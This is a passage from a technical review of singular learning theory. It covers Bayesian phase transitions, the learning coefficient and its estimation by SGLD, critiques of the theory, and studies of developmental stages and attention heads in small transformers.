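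The paper is a position paper, and its authors list several objections to their own view. Most of their examples need regularization or training noise in addition to symmetry, some of the phenomena also occur without symmetry, and a more general principle may explain the role of symmetry.

### Forgetting digits under regularization

Ersoy, Cardozo Licha and Wiesner (2025), in *Phase transitions reveal hierarchical structure in deep neural networks*, looked for a hierarchy by making a trained network lose what it had learned. They added a penalty β‖w‖² to the error, where ‖w‖ is the distance of the parameters from zero, and raised β in small steps, retraining the network to convergence each time. The network had two hidden layers of 128 units and classified handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset.

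The error rose in jumps, five of which were pronounced. At some jumps the network lost the ability to recognise several digits, and at others only one. Three networks that had converged to different solutions produced indistinguishable error curves, and the jumps remained when the learning rate was increased tenfold.

The paper attributes the jumps to the shape of the error. Where the error curves downwards along the path towards zero, the penalised loss can have two minima, one with a small error and large weights and one with a larger error and smaller weights. As β rises, the second minimum eventually becomes the lower one, and the network jumps across the saddle between them. Near one of the jumps, the paper reports a direction in which the curvature turned negative, as this explanation requires.

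For the linear network with one hidden layer, one can calculate the effect of the same penalty. Transmitting a mode with strength a adds a penalty of at least 2βa. For a mode with singular value s, minimising ½(s − a)² + 2βa gives a = s − 2β, or zero if that is negative. As β rises, the network trained on the four living things loses the contrasts between siblings at β = 0.5, the contrast between animals and plants at about 0.87 and everything else at about 1.32. This reverses the order in which the network learned them, and the singular values of the data determine both orders. Each mode's strength falls continuously to zero, which is consistent with Ersoy and colleagues' statement that jumps appear only in deeper networks.

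If something similar happens with the digits, then the order of forgetting comes from the data, and the depth of the model turns a gradual loss into a sudden one. The experiment cannot confirm this because it used only one data set, with no known underlying tree. Ersoy and colleagues interpret the order in which digits disappear as the network's own hierarchy of features, but that order is only a ranking and doesn't show that some digits are nested within broader groups. A better test would use data generated from a known tree, rearrange the tree while keeping the architecture fixed, and check whether the jumps change accordingly.

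The paper also leaves open how the path under a growing penalty relates to the path of ordinary training. Mathematically, the penalty path has more in common with Bayesian inference than with ordinary training. With a Gaussian prior centred on zero, raising β moves the most probable parameters in the same way as reducing the number of observations, so the jumps resemble internal model selection in reverse. But the penalised loss compares only the lowest point of each minimum and leaves out the surrounding volume, on which the Bayesian explanation depends.

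## 2022 to 2026: the Bayesian explanation is applied to neural networks and disputed

In Bayesian inference, the posterior probability of a region is an integral over the whole region, so the volume around a solution matters. Watanabe saw in 2000 that one large model can therefore behave like a series of increasingly large models. Twenty years later, mathematicians at the University of Melbourne began to argue that the same mechanism operates in modern neural networks.

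*Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (Murfet, Wei and colleagues, 2020; journal version 2022) made the first case for applying the Bayesian explanation to neural networks. One experiment tested whether a simpler true distribution gives a lower learning coefficient, λ. It used a network with five hidden ReLU units and 21 parameters, and true functions built from three, four or five such units. The estimates of λ were 0.526, 0.540 and 0.555. They rise as predicted, but the evidence is weak because the steps are smaller than most of the standard deviations, which reach 0.027. The estimates are also far below the λ of 8 that a count of the directions that matter gives for the five-unit function. Murfet, Wei and colleagues concluded that the divergence is far from quadratic near the solutions, but a sampler that explored the posterior badly could produce the same numbers, and they had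 no exact value to compare with.

Pepin Lehalleur, Wei, Murfet, Jesse Hoogland and colleagues give the fullest version of the argument. The data determine the loss at every parameter setting, and therefore which regions of parameter space fit well and how degenerate each one is. The posterior depends on a tradeoff between a region's loss and its degeneracy. If the data have structure, a solution that uses it should need fewer effective parameters to reach a given accuracy, so it can be both accurate and degenerate. The group adds that a network achieves a low loss by compressing its data, and that one good way to compress them is to represent the process that generated them. If training resembles Bayesian inference, networks should then end up with the structure of that process.

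Of these steps, only the weighing of loss against degeneracy is a theorem, and it holds for Bayesian inference.

### The price of a better fit

Take two separate regions of parameter space, U and V, whose best points are u and v. The posterior probability of U after n observations is

p(U) = Z(U)/Z(W), where Z(U) = ∫ exp(−n ℓ(w)) φ(w) dw over U.

Here ℓ is the average loss on the data, φ is the prior and W is the whole parameter space. Z(W) cancels when one compares the two regions. Applying the free energy formula to each region separately gives

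log [p(U)/p(V)] = n(ℓ(v) − ℓ(u)) + (λ(v) − λ(u)) log n + smaller terms.

Suppose that V fits better but U is more degenerate. The first term is then negative and grows in proportion to n, while the second is positive and grows only like log n. U is more probable at first and V is more probable later. If one ignores the smaller terms, the change comes when

n/log n = (gap in λ)/(gap in loss).

If the loss gap is 0.001 nats per observation (a nat is about 1.44 bits) and the gap in λ is 2.5, the right-hand side is 2,500 and the crossover comes at about 25,000 observations. U is about 450,000 times as probable as V with 10,000 observations, but V is billions of times as probable as U with 50,000. The odds swing from ten to one for U to ten to one against it within about 5,000 observations, and this sudden reversal is a Bayesian phase transition.

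The formula gives only an approximate crossover point. If the smaller terms favour U by 3 nats, the crossover comes about 3,300 observations later. If V contains the exact truth, chance typically changes the difference in total log-likelihood by about 7 nats at this sample size, which can shift the crossover by several thousand observations in either direction.

When two regions fit equally well, the odds in favour of the more degenerate one grow like n raised to the difference in λ, with no crossover. So in this case, as Wang and Murfet put it, the coefficient determines which algorithm the posterior favours.

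Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues see a safety problem here. Suppose V is the behaviour the developers intended and U is a simpler approximation that goes wrong in unusual situations. Even if the training data specify V perfectly, a Bayesian with too few data would prefer U.

### Does symmetry in the data lower the coefficient?

This mechanism can give networks the structure of their data only if solutions that share the structure have lower coefficients than equally accurate solutions that don't. One can make this precise for symmetries of the data that a model can imitate by transforming its parameters. If such a symmetry is continuous, like a rotation, and the transformation changes the parameters' values, the loss is flat in a direction along which the parameters change.

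Suppose a cloud of points in the plane follows a bell curve centred on zero, and a model describes it by its spread along two perpendicular axes and the angle of those axes. If the true cloud is elongated, changing any of the three parameters changes the distribution, and the coefficient λ is 3/2. If the cloud is round, turning the axes has no effect, and this symmetry lowers λ to 1.

A second model describes the same bell curves by two variances and a covariance. Each cloud, including a round one, corresponds to one parameter setting, so λ is always 3/2. If a larger model contained both descriptions in separate regions, both would fit a round cloud perfectly, but after 10,000 observations the description with the angle would have about 100 times the posterior probability of the other, apart from constant factors.

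So a solution that can imitate a symmetry of the data can have a lower coefficient than one that can't. But this depends on how the model uses its parameters, and in this example the two descriptions make identical predictions. The argument also explains little about hierarchies. The symmetries of a family tree are exchanges, such as swapping two sibling species with the same role. An exchange is discrete, so by itself it produces isolated copies of a solution and no flat direction.

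### Polygons in a toy model

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, tested the crossover formula on a network small enough to analyse. Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. In the toy model, each input is a list of six numbers, and only one of them, chosen at random, differs from zero. The network has to compress the list into two numbers and then reconstruct it. Its output is

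ReLU(WᵀWx + b),

where W has two rows and six columns and b contains six biases, which makes 18 parameters. Each column of W belongs to one of the six features, and one can draw it as an arrow in the plane.

The most important solutions are regular polygons. In the hexagon, six arrows of equal length point in evenly spaced directions. The pentagon has five such arrows, and the network does not represent the sixth feature. A variant of the pentagon has a positive bias for that feature. Chen and colleagues proved that these solutions are critical points of the loss and derived their coefficients.

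| Solution | Loss | λ |
|---|---|---|
| pentagon | 0.06874 | 7 |
| pentagon with a positive sixth bias | 0.06180 | 8.5 |
| hexagon | 0.04819 | 8.5 |

One can check these values by counting the parameters that affect the loss. Rotating the whole figure never changes the loss, so 17 of the 18 parameters matter at the hexagon and λ = 17/2. At the pentagon, the sixth arrow and its bias can also vary within limits, which frees three more parameters, so λ = 14/2. In the variant, these three parameters are no longer free, because the sixth arrow must have length zero and its bias must be exactly 1/12.

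Moving from the pentagon to the hexagon lowers the loss by 0.02055 and raises λ by 1.5. Based on these two differences alone, the predicted crossover is at about 445 observations. The prior penalises large parameters, and the hexagon's are larger, so it adds about 2.75 to the hexagon's free energy and delays the predicted crossover to 601 observations.

Chen and colleagues then sampled the posterior directly, with ten data sets at each sample size. The hexagon replaced the pentagon between 600 and 700 observations. This is good evidence that the formula can work at modest sample sizes, at least in a model with 18 parameters. But about a quarter of the predicted number comes from the prior, which the comparison of loss and λ leaves out.

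Training by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) gave a different result. In one set of runs, the networks started near a square and trained on 1,000 examples. The loss stayed on plateaus that matched the known polygons, and about a quarter of 30 runs jumped from one plateau to another. Each drop in the loss came with a rise in the estimated LLC. The paper lists eight kinds of jump across all its experiments. Most are between variants of the square, one is from a square to the pentagon, and one is from the pentagon to its variant.

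No SGD run moved from the pentagon to the hexagon, the one transition that Chen and colleagues had confirmed in the posterior. By their formula, with 1,000 observations the hexagon is about 1,700 times as probable as the pentagon and about 50,000 times as probable as the variant. Some runs therefore stopped at a pentagon even though the posterior strongly favors the hexagon. Chen and colleagues suggest that such regions may be too far apart for SGD, or that high barriers may separate them.

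They propose a weaker connection, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis: whenever training jumps from one solution to another, there is a Bayesian transition between the same two solutions at some sample size. In their analysis, this holds for six of the eight jumps and is uncertain for the other two, whose Bayesian transitions would require very small samples.

If one ignores constant terms, a region with a lower loss and a higher λ than another becomes the more probable of the two at some sample size. The hypothesis then requires only that λ rises when the loss drops, and neither region has to be the most probable overall. The pentagon and its variant switch order of probability at about 1,600 observations, when the hexagon is far more probable than both.

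The toy model also can't show whether degeneracy reflects a hierarchy, because its six features are unrelated and interchangeable. The hexagon represents all six in the same way, which matches the symmetry of the data, but the pentagon is more degenerate.

### Gradient descent is not Bayesian inference

The most common objection to the Bayesian explanation is that nobody trains large networks by Bayesian inference. Levine accepts that the theory is exact only for Bayesian learning but argues that ordinary training is closer to it than it looks, since Khan and Rue have derived SGD and many other training methods as approximations of a single Bayesian rule. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues point to an experiment by Carroll and colleagues in which transformers learning to fit straight-line relationships first approached a general solution with a lower estimated LLC, then moved to a memorised one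 with a higher estimated LLC, much as a posterior might as the amount of data grows. The experiment shows only that the two sequences are similar, and *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) still describes the connection between Bayesian transitions and training stages as a conjecture.

Part of the difficulty is that training time and sample size are different. In grokking, a network fits its training data early, performs badly on new data for a long time and then suddenly improves. The data set stays the same throughout, so a larger sample cannot cause the improvement. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) therefore ask separately which solution the posterior favours and when SGD reaches it.

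They studied networks that add whole numbers modulo a prime p and whose hidden units square their input. They proved that, for a typical solution, each hidden unit adds (3p − 1)/2 to λ, up to a ceiling, which is 79 per unit when p = 53. A special solution that uses fewer distinct units can have a lower λ. In their account, grokking is a move from a memorising solution to a generalising one with a lower LLC. The LLC they estimated during training followed the onset of generalisation.

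This account fits the Bayesian preference but not the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. If the generalising solution has both the lower loss and the lower λ, a Bayesian prefers it at every sample size, apart from the effect of constant terms. The long delay is then due entirely to the dynamics of SGD.

What could make SGD move towards a singularity at all? A participant in the online discussion of *My impression of singular learning theory* could see why it would find broad valleys, but not why it would be drawn to the points where valleys meet. In the simplest case one can calculate the answer. Suppose that a network predicts abx and the correct prediction is zero, so that the loss is proportional to a²b² and the solutions form the familiar cross. Let g be the derivative of the loss on one example with respect to the product ab. A step with learning rate η replaces a by a − ηgb and b by b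 − ηga. After the step,

(new a)² − (new b)² = (1 − η²g²)(a² − b²).

If the data are noisy, g keeps differing from zero, and each small step shrinks the gap between a² and b². Meanwhile the gradient keeps ab close to zero. The gap and the product can both be small only near the centre of the cross, so the noise drives SGD towards the singularity. If there is no noise, g is zero as soon as the prediction is right, and the parameters stay where they reached the cross.

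In the experiments in *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD*, SGD ended up where the Bayesian posterior concentrates in one two-dimensional loss landscape but not in another. In the first, the loss rises quadratically on both sides of a line of solutions that leads to a more degenerate point, and SGD zigzagged along the line to that point. In the second, the loss rises more slowly beside the line. SGD stopped on the line and stayed there, although no barrier blocked its way, while the posterior became increasingly concentrated on the most degenerate point.

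For example, if a network predicts a²b²x, the derivatives with respect to a and b are both zero wherever its prediction is correct, so even noisy examples don't change a or b. The post generalizes this to models that are linear in their inputs by showing that, near a critical point, the noise in an SGD step has a covariance proportional to the Hessian. The most degenerate directions therefore have no noise, so SGD can't explore them.

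In the post's one-dimensional experiments, whether a run escaped its first minimum depended much more on the learning rate and the sharpness of that minimum than on the batch size. With a large enough learning rate, all runs crossed a barrier from a sharp minimum to a degenerate one. When both minima were degenerate, no run escaped.

Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, gives a general mathematical result for Langevin dynamics, a related process in which the parameters follow the gradient while random noise pushes them with equal strength in every direction. Larsson starts the process at a solution and studies how it drifts along the set of solutions when the gradient is much stronger than the noise. He divides that set into layers according to λ and m, and derives a candidate for the limiting motion within each layer.

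On the cross a²b² = 0, the valley along the a-axis has a width proportional to 1/a at a given loss, so a random walk in it drifts towards the wider part near the centre. In Larsson's heuristic calculation, the drift is also proportional to 1/a, and the process reaches the centre and stays there. For a²b⁴, a process that starts on the line with λ = 1/2 moves along it until it hits the line with λ = 1/4, then wanders along that line forever. In general, the calculation suggests that the process passes through increasingly degenerate layers until it reaches the most degenerate one it can get to without leaving the set of solutions.

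Larsson has not proved that the full process converges to this limit or that the motions in separate layers join into one. His method requires noise of equal strength in every direction, but in the toy experiments SGD's noise had a covariance given by the Hessian. The method also requires an analytic loss, which ReLU networks don't have. It describes movement within one connected set of solutions, whereas the crossover formula compares separate regions, so SGD would have to move between regions to follow the formula.

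The two methods also predict differently, because the λ/n law for the error applies to predictions averaged over the posterior. Murfet and colleagues compared these averaged predictions with predictions from the single most probable parameter setting in small networks. In one architecture, averaging over the parameters of only the last two layers gave an error of about 3.1/n, while the single setting gave 5.3/n.

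### How much data the theory needs

The formula with λ log n becomes exact as n grows without limit and the number of parameters stays fixed. Real networks have so many parameters that they may never come close to this limit.

Concentration at a singularity can be slow even with two parameters. Suppose a and b each range from 0 to 1, the loss is a²b², and the tolerance is 0.0001, which is roughly what 10,000 observations can distinguish. Only 18% of the parameters with loss within that tolerance lie in the corner where both a and b are below 0.1. At a tolerance of 10⁻¹², the share is still only 69%. This case is unfavourable because the zero-loss set is a cross whose centre and arms have the same λ and differ only in multiplicity, but it shows that the most singular point need not dominate at realistic sample sizes.

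Dmitry Vaintrob argues in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* (SLT stands for singular learning theory) that most real networks cannot reach the limit. In the worst case, the amount of data needed to guarantee the theory's predictions grows exponentially with the number of parameters. Also, if a network represents its target only approximately, a tiny change in the loss can remove an exact singularity and change λ.

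Vaintrob gives two examples in which he says the theory fails even for Bayesian learning. In the first, wide networks learn modular addition. Mean-field theory, a method from physics, correctly predicts the free energy, whose main term is a fixed amount per neuron and does not come from any region around a singularity. In the second, a weight matrix is factorised into two smaller ones. If many of the matrix's singular values are exactly zero, λ has a nontrivial, calculable value. In real networks the singular values decline gradually, with the i-th value roughly i^(−0.3) to i^(−0.5). With an exponent of −0.4, the hundredth value is 0.1585 and the next is 0.1579, so treating everything after the hundredth as zero is arbitrary. Vaintrob reports that such a cut-off gives the wrong free energy, including how it grows with n.

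The toy model of superposition is a partial answer, since the formula predicted its transition correctly at about 600 observations. Watanabe and Amari's calculations also show that a singularity can affect learning when the truth is only close to it. Neither result shows that λ log n is a good approximation for a large network. Vaintrob thinks the quantities researchers measure, including the estimated LLC, are informative. In his view, they describe how the posterior responds to small changes, as heat capacity describes a gas, but their usefulness is not evidence that singularities explain them. His criticism on this point stands, and it affects how to interpret any LLC measured in a real network.

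### Where the preference for simplicity comes from

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Joar Skalse raised a different objection in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*. He accepts the theory's treatment of training as Bayesian, because he considers SGD similar enough to sampling, but he argues that the theory doesn't explain why networks with far more parameters than data points find functions that work on new data. Classical statistics already explains good performance with unlimited data, so another theory of that case doesn't help. With limited data, the explanation must lie in the prior and in how parameters map to functions, and Skalse argues that singular learning theory abstracts away from both.

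His example is a polynomial of degree four with 15 parameters,

θ₁ + θ₂θ₃x + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x³ + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅x⁴.

According to Skalse, complicated solutions such as x⁴ have the lowest λ here, because more parameters can change without affecting them. However, a calculation gives λ = 5/2 for every polynomial in the family. With data at enough different values of x, each coefficient contributes 1/2 to λ, whether or not it is zero and however many parameters it is a product of. The multiplicity is 11 for the zero function and 7 for x⁴, which slightly favours the simpler one.

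His general point still holds, because other models do behave as he describes. One example is the family (1 − b²)x⁴. The function x⁴ corresponds to b = 0, where the loss rises like b⁴ and λ = 1/4. The zero function corresponds to b = 1 or −1, where λ = 1/2. Since x⁴ has the smaller λ, it is simpler than the zero function for a Bayesian learner using this family.

Murfet accepted in his reply that such models exist. In the theory, λ measures the complexity of representing a distribution with the parameters of a particular model. It was not meant to measure the length of the shortest program that computes the function, a quantity closer to what people mean by simplicity. Skalse endorsed this as a clear statement of his own point. Both therefore agree that the theory does not guarantee that a network's low-λ solutions are the ones a person would call simple.

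Skalse's own explanation is that in neural networks, functions with short descriptions correspond to exponentially more parameter settings than other functions do. In his account, training resembles drawing at random from the settings that fit the data, so it usually finds a function with a short description. If that is true, he argues, the mathematics of singularities is unnecessary. Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, replied that such research is itself a study of singular models, and that one could investigate how it relates to λ.

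*My impression of singular learning theory* agrees with Skalse, but in a simpler setting. If a computer stores parameters with finite precision, one can count how many settings compute each function, and the functions with many settings are the simple ones. Defenders of the theory replied in the discussion that this count doesn't distinguish the centre of the cross from its arms. The post's author saw little use in distinguishing them, because every point on the cross computes the same function. He is right if the goal is to predict a network's output. But parameters with the same output can have very different hidden layers, as in Saxe's linear network, so the distinction could matter for explaining what structure a network has inside.

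Critics also object that λ depends on the true distribution, which nobody knows in advance. They say a useful theory would predict from the network alone whether it will do well on new data. Defenders of the theory consider the dependence an advantage. As Murfet and colleagues note, the same network can memorise random labels or learn to classify real images, so no property of the network alone can explain why it succeeds on one task and not the other. Researchers can also estimate the LLC from a sample without knowing the true distribution. This reply is convincing as a point about explanation, but the estimate requires a trained network, so it describes the outcome of learning and cannot predict it.

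A further problem is that no parameter setting of a language model gives the exact distribution of human text. In 2020, Murfet and colleagues listed such unrealisable distributions among the open problems, along with the relation between SGD and the posterior.

The influence of the data is also limited, because the architecture determines which sets of parameters compute the same function, and therefore which kinds of degeneracy are possible. The data only determine which of these functions fit. For example, the same round cloud of data produces an extra flat direction in one of its two descriptions but not in the other. A network can prefer solutions shaped like the hierarchy in its data only if its architecture already makes those solutions more degenerate than the alternatives. Latent tree models do this by design, but even in them λ distinguishes between trees only when some of the correlations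 are missing. No comparable theorem exists for transformers.

### When flatness stops learning

*When Flatter Is Not Always Better* (2026), from the Munich Center for Machine Learning, describes an ICML 2026 paper in which seeking out the flattest regions sometimes made training worse, although one might expect it to help if degenerate regions are good. Leonardo Galli, Wiebke Bartolomaeus, Holger Rauhut and colleagues developed methods that choose the largest step size at which training remains stable. In their setting, large steps often led to regions with the lowest possible sharpness.

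Some runs reached these regions very early. The gradients in their hidden layers then became tiny, and their accuracy stayed close to random guessing. Other runs stayed near the flattest regions without entering them, and many of these ended with low training loss and high test accuracy. Limiting the largest steps turned failed runs into successful ones.

The result doesn't contradict singular learning theory. Sharpness measures curvature, while λ measures how volume shrinks, and the theory predicts a preference for degeneracy only among solutions with a similar loss. As data accumulate, a flat region with a high loss becomes less probable, and the posterior eventually concentrates elsewhere. The experiment is another case in which SGD remained in a region that the posterior would leave.

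The objection about separate regions remains unanswered. Nobody has shown that ordinary SGD, in a network of realistic size, settles on one of several distant solutions in the way the crossover formula describes, and in the toy model it did not. The objection about architecture is also open, and it bears more directly on hierarchies. Even exact Bayesian learning would give a network the structure of its data only if the network's parameters made that structure simple to represent, an assumption nobody has proved for networks that learn from hierarchical data.

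## 2023 to 2025: measuring effective dimension while transformers learn

Nobody can calculate the learning coefficient of a transformer exactly, because the only known exact method, Hironaka's change of coordinates, is infeasible for a loss with millions of parameters. Researchers who want to know whether effective dimension changes as a transformer learns must estimate it, and most use a procedure that Lau and colleagues introduced in 2023.

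### Estimating λ with a random walk

The procedure starts from a network's parameters w* and lets them wander. At each step, the computer draws a small batch of data, moves the parameters slightly downhill on that batch, pulls them back towards w* and adds random noise. The technical name is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, or SGLD. One step is

Δw = (ε/2) · [ −nβ ∇L(w) + γ(w* − w) ] + noise of variance ε,

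where L is the average loss on the batch, ε sets the step size and γ is the strength of the restraint. The number β, an inverse temperature, sets the weight of the loss relative to the noise. If the walk works as intended, it visits parameters in proportion to exp(−nβL(w) − ½γ‖w − w*‖²), which is a Bayesian posterior confined to the neighbourhood of w*. The estimate is then

λ̂ = nβ · (average loss during the walk − loss at w*).

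This formula follows from the volume law. If the multiplicity is 1, the density of parameters whose loss exceeds the minimum by t is proportional to t^(λ−1), as in Watanabe's proof. The walk weights that density by exp(−nβt), so the average of t is λ/(nβ). In a degenerate neighbourhood, a larger share of the parameters have a low loss, so the average excess is small.

Lau and colleagues set β to 1/log n, a value for which Watanabe had proved that the estimate becomes correct on average as n grows. With a large data set, this choice requires such small steps that the walk explores little, so later studies use a lower nβ. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (Chen and Murfet, 2025) reports nβ = 10 and γ = 300 for a language model with 6.9 billion parameters.

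At such settings, the estimate can be far from λ even with perfect sampling. For the loss a²b² on the unit square, λ = 1/2, but a perfect sampler without a restraint would return 0.39 at nβ = 1,000 and 0.27 at nβ = 10. The logarithm in the volume law causes this gap, and its effect shrinks very slowly as nβ grows.

The restraint also distorts the result. In a direction where the loss has curvature h, the contribution to the estimate is

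½ · h / (h + γ/(nβ))

instead of ½. With Chen and Murfet's settings, γ/(nβ) is 30, so a direction with curvature 30 counts for half of what it should, and one with curvature 1 for about 3%. The true LLC doesn't depend on curvature at all, as long as it isn't zero.

This probably explains a puzzling result in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025). Fitting polynomials to inputs from a short interval gave LLC estimates below half the number of coefficients, which is the value for a regular model. Lakkapragada suggests that the short interval makes the model singular, but the model stays regular because two different polynomials never agree on a whole interval. A likelier reason is that x²⁰ is below a millionth for inputs between −0.5 and 0.5, so its coefficient affects the loss too little for a short, restrained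 walk to detect.

### Checks and failures

Deep linear networks provide the best check, because Aoyagi's formula gives their exact coefficients. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) found that the estimates agreed with the formula in networks of up to 100 million parameters. However, the formula gives the learning coefficient of the whole model, which is the smallest LLC on the fibre, and training might end at a point with a larger one. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, avoided this problem with a benchmark that constructs parameters with different known LLCs within one network. Of the five sampling methods they tried, the most faithful was a version of SGLD that adapts each parameter's steps to the recent size of its gradient.

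It is unclear why the method works. Existing proofs that such walks sample correctly assume that the gradient grows at most in proportion to the distance travelled. In a linear network with N layers, the loss is a polynomial of degree 2N, so with two or more layers its gradient grows faster than that. For example, the loss w⁴/4 has gradient w³, so a walk that subtracts 0.01 times the gradient at each step goes from w = 20 to −60 and then to 2,100. Small steps and a restraint usually prevent this divergence, but no theorem guarantees that they will.

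*Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes how the estimate can fail in practice. If the gradient term is too large, the estimate explodes. If the steps are too small, the walk ends before the estimate settles. If the restraint is too weak, the walk moves away to parameters with a lower loss. Settings that work at the end of training can fail earlier in the same run.

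The most serious problem is that the LLC is defined only at a minimum, and a network in the middle of training is rarely at one. If the loss has a slope s in some direction, the walk drifts downhill until the restraint stops it. If the loss has no curvature in that direction, this drift lowers the estimate by (nβs)²/γ. With nβ = 10 and γ = 300, a slope of 1 lowers the estimate by about 0.33 and a slope of 10 lowers it by about 33. A stronger restraint reduces this error but also hides more of the shallow directions. Hoogland and colleagues obtained stable estimates throughout training once the restraint was strong enough, and they call the theoretical explanation an open problem.

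All this makes the absolute values doubtful. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) say that they cannot guarantee the accuracy of their values for transformers, but that they have reason to trust the order, so if one estimate is higher than another, the true coefficient is probably higher too.

### Stages in two small transformers

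Hoogland and colleagues estimated the LLC throughout the training of two transformers. The first has about three million parameters and learned to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in ordinary text. It has two layers of attention heads, the components that let a transformer use information from earlier tokens.

The second has about 50,000 parameters and learned linear regression. Each input sequence contains example pairs (x, y), where y is a weighted sum of the numbers in x plus noise. The weights are different in every sequence, so the network has to infer them from the examples, which is called in-context learning.

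Boundaries were placed wherever the LLC curve levelled off, and the network's behaviour and internal structure were then checked for changes between them.

| Network | Training steps | Estimated LLC | What the network acquires |
|---|---|---|---|
| language | 0–900 | rises | common pairs of tokens |
| language | 900–6,500 | rises | common sequences of three or four tokens |
| language | 6,500–8,500 | falls | heads that attend to the previous token |
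| language | 8,500–17,000 | rises | induction heads |
| regression | 0–1,000 | rises | the best prediction that ignores the examples |
| regression | 1,000–40,000 | rises | in-context learning |
| regression | 40,000–320,000 (two stages) | falls | better predictions for typical inputs, worse ones for unusually large inputs |

If B followed A earlier in the text and A appears again, an induction head helps to predict B. In one sample, the network became much better at completing an unusual surname that had already appeared in the text. Induction needs a head in the first layer that attends to the previous token and another in the second layer that uses its output. These heads had begun to work together in the second stage, before any measurable change in the predictions or in what the heads attended to.

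Both networks also went through a fifth stage that showed no significant change. Four more training runs gave similar stages for both networks, although the language model's late training varied. In the regression network, measurements based on the Hessian revealed only one of the four boundaries.

These are good reasons to think that the LLC curve contains real information about the network. But the boundaries were drawn before the search for matching changes, which used measures that earlier research on induction heads had suggested. The boundaries also depend on how much one smooths the curve and on the use of a logarithmic time scale.

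The language model learned token pairs before longer sequences. Cagnetta's networks similarly learned their artificial grammar level by level, and correlations in the data explain that order without the LLC. Ordinary text has no known tree to compare the language model's stages with, so the stages can't show that the model followed a hierarchy in its data.

### One head, or one kind of text

A single LLC for a whole network doesn't show which part of it changed. Wang and colleagues therefore refined the measure in two ways. They varied only the weights of one attention head while keeping the rest of the network fixed, or they measured the loss on a different kind of text. One can combine the two, for instance to measure how precisely code constrains one head.

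They applied this to the same kind of two-layer language model. The curves of all the heads looked similar at first, but separated into groups during training. A standard clustering algorithm, given only the curves, sorted the heads into the same types as an analysis of their behaviour. The types included previous-token heads and induction heads, and most of the other heads were "multigram" heads, which memorise common token sequences. In the second layer, heads that had memorised more sequences tended to have higher LLCs, while heads that follow a simple rule, such as induction or matching brackets, had lower ones. Heads with low LLCs were therefore the ones whose behaviour could be described briefly, at least in this small model.

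The two induction heads had almost the same LLC when the loss was measured on general text, but one had a much higher LLC when it was measured on code. The researchers predicted from this that it specialises in patterns common in code. They tested this by disabling each head in turn and looking for the tokens that became hardest to predict. For the head with the higher LLC on code, these tokens more often involved punctuation and special characters.

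A second use, with text generated by a one-layer transformer as the data, led to an unexpected finding. Such text contains simple token sequences but not those that require two layers. On this text, the LLCs of the first layer's multigram heads fell from the third stage onwards, relative to their LLCs on real text. It looked as if these heads were switching from predicting simple sequences to helping predict more complex ones. Other methods supported this interpretation, and the researchers concluded that heads in both layers work together to predict complex sequences, in a circuit that nobody had described before.

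This is the strongest evidence that the LLC can detect structure, because it led to predictions that other methods could test. But a head's refined LLC depends on the rest of the network. If another head does the same job, the loss may hardly change when the first head's weights change, so the first head will have a low LLC even if it has learned a great deal. The refined LLC therefore measures how much the current solution relies on a head's exact weights, which is related to, but different from, what the head has learned.

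### A solution that forms and then fades

In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) studied a transformer that learned a general method and later stopped using it. The transformer has 2.65 million parameters and learned a regression task like the one above, with 16 examples per sequence and eight hidden weights, but the weights came from a fixed list of M possible rules.

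A network can do this task in two ways. It can estimate the weights from the examples with ridge regression, a standard method that treats any weights as possible and so also works for rules outside the list. Or it can memorise the list and work out which rule fits the examples. The second method is more accurate on the training data but fails on new rules.

With 128 rules or fewer, the trained networks behaved as if they had memorised the list. With 362 or more, they behaved like ridge regression. With 16 to 128 rules, the networks first moved towards ridge regression during training and then away from it, so their error on new rules fell and later rose.

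Carroll and colleagues explain this by the same tradeoff between loss and λ that governs the Bayesian posterior. A short list takes few parameters to store, and memorising it is much more accurate than ridge regression, so the network should memorise it directly. A longer list takes more parameters and brings a smaller gain in accuracy, so the network should learn ridge regression first. The measurements mostly fit this explanation. The gap in loss shrinks as M grows, and the estimated LLC of the memorising networks rises with M, passing that of ridge regression at about the point where the detour begins. But the LLC stops rising above M = 32. Carroll and colleagues suspect that the networks above that point memorised their lists incompletely.

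The data in this experiment come from a list of M rules, so memorising the list matches the data-generating process. Ridge regression ignores the list but has the lower LLC for the longer lists. A preference for degeneracy would therefore move the network away from the structure of its data for a while, and the network would return only because memorising the list fits the data better.

The explanation also has gaps. LLCs could be estimated only for fully trained networks, so the value for ridge regression comes from networks trained on very many rules rather than from the temporary solution itself. The theory also predicts that networks trained on any finite list of rules should eventually switch from ridge regression to a solution based on that list, yet networks with long lists never did. Perhaps training was too short, the network was too small, or gradient descent doesn't follow the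 Bayesian tradeoff. Changing M changes both the loss and the LLC, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

### Which patterns the estimate can register

No transformer learns every regularity in its training text. Chen and Murfet ask which of these regularities affect an estimated LLC. They start with a table of the probability of each continuation y (rows) after each context x (columns). They multiply each column by the square root of its context's probability, then use singular value decomposition to split the table into modes, as Saxe and colleagues did for the four living things.

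The simplest mode is a pair x, y in which neither part ever occurs without the other. Its singular value is the square root of its probability, which is 0.01 for a pair that occurs once in 10,000 cases and 0.001 for one in a million. In a large collection of real text, one mode links contexts such as "in response" and "in order" to the word "to", and others involve closing brackets or line breaks. The calculation for these examples leaves out the weighting by probability, so the results only suggest what the full method would find.

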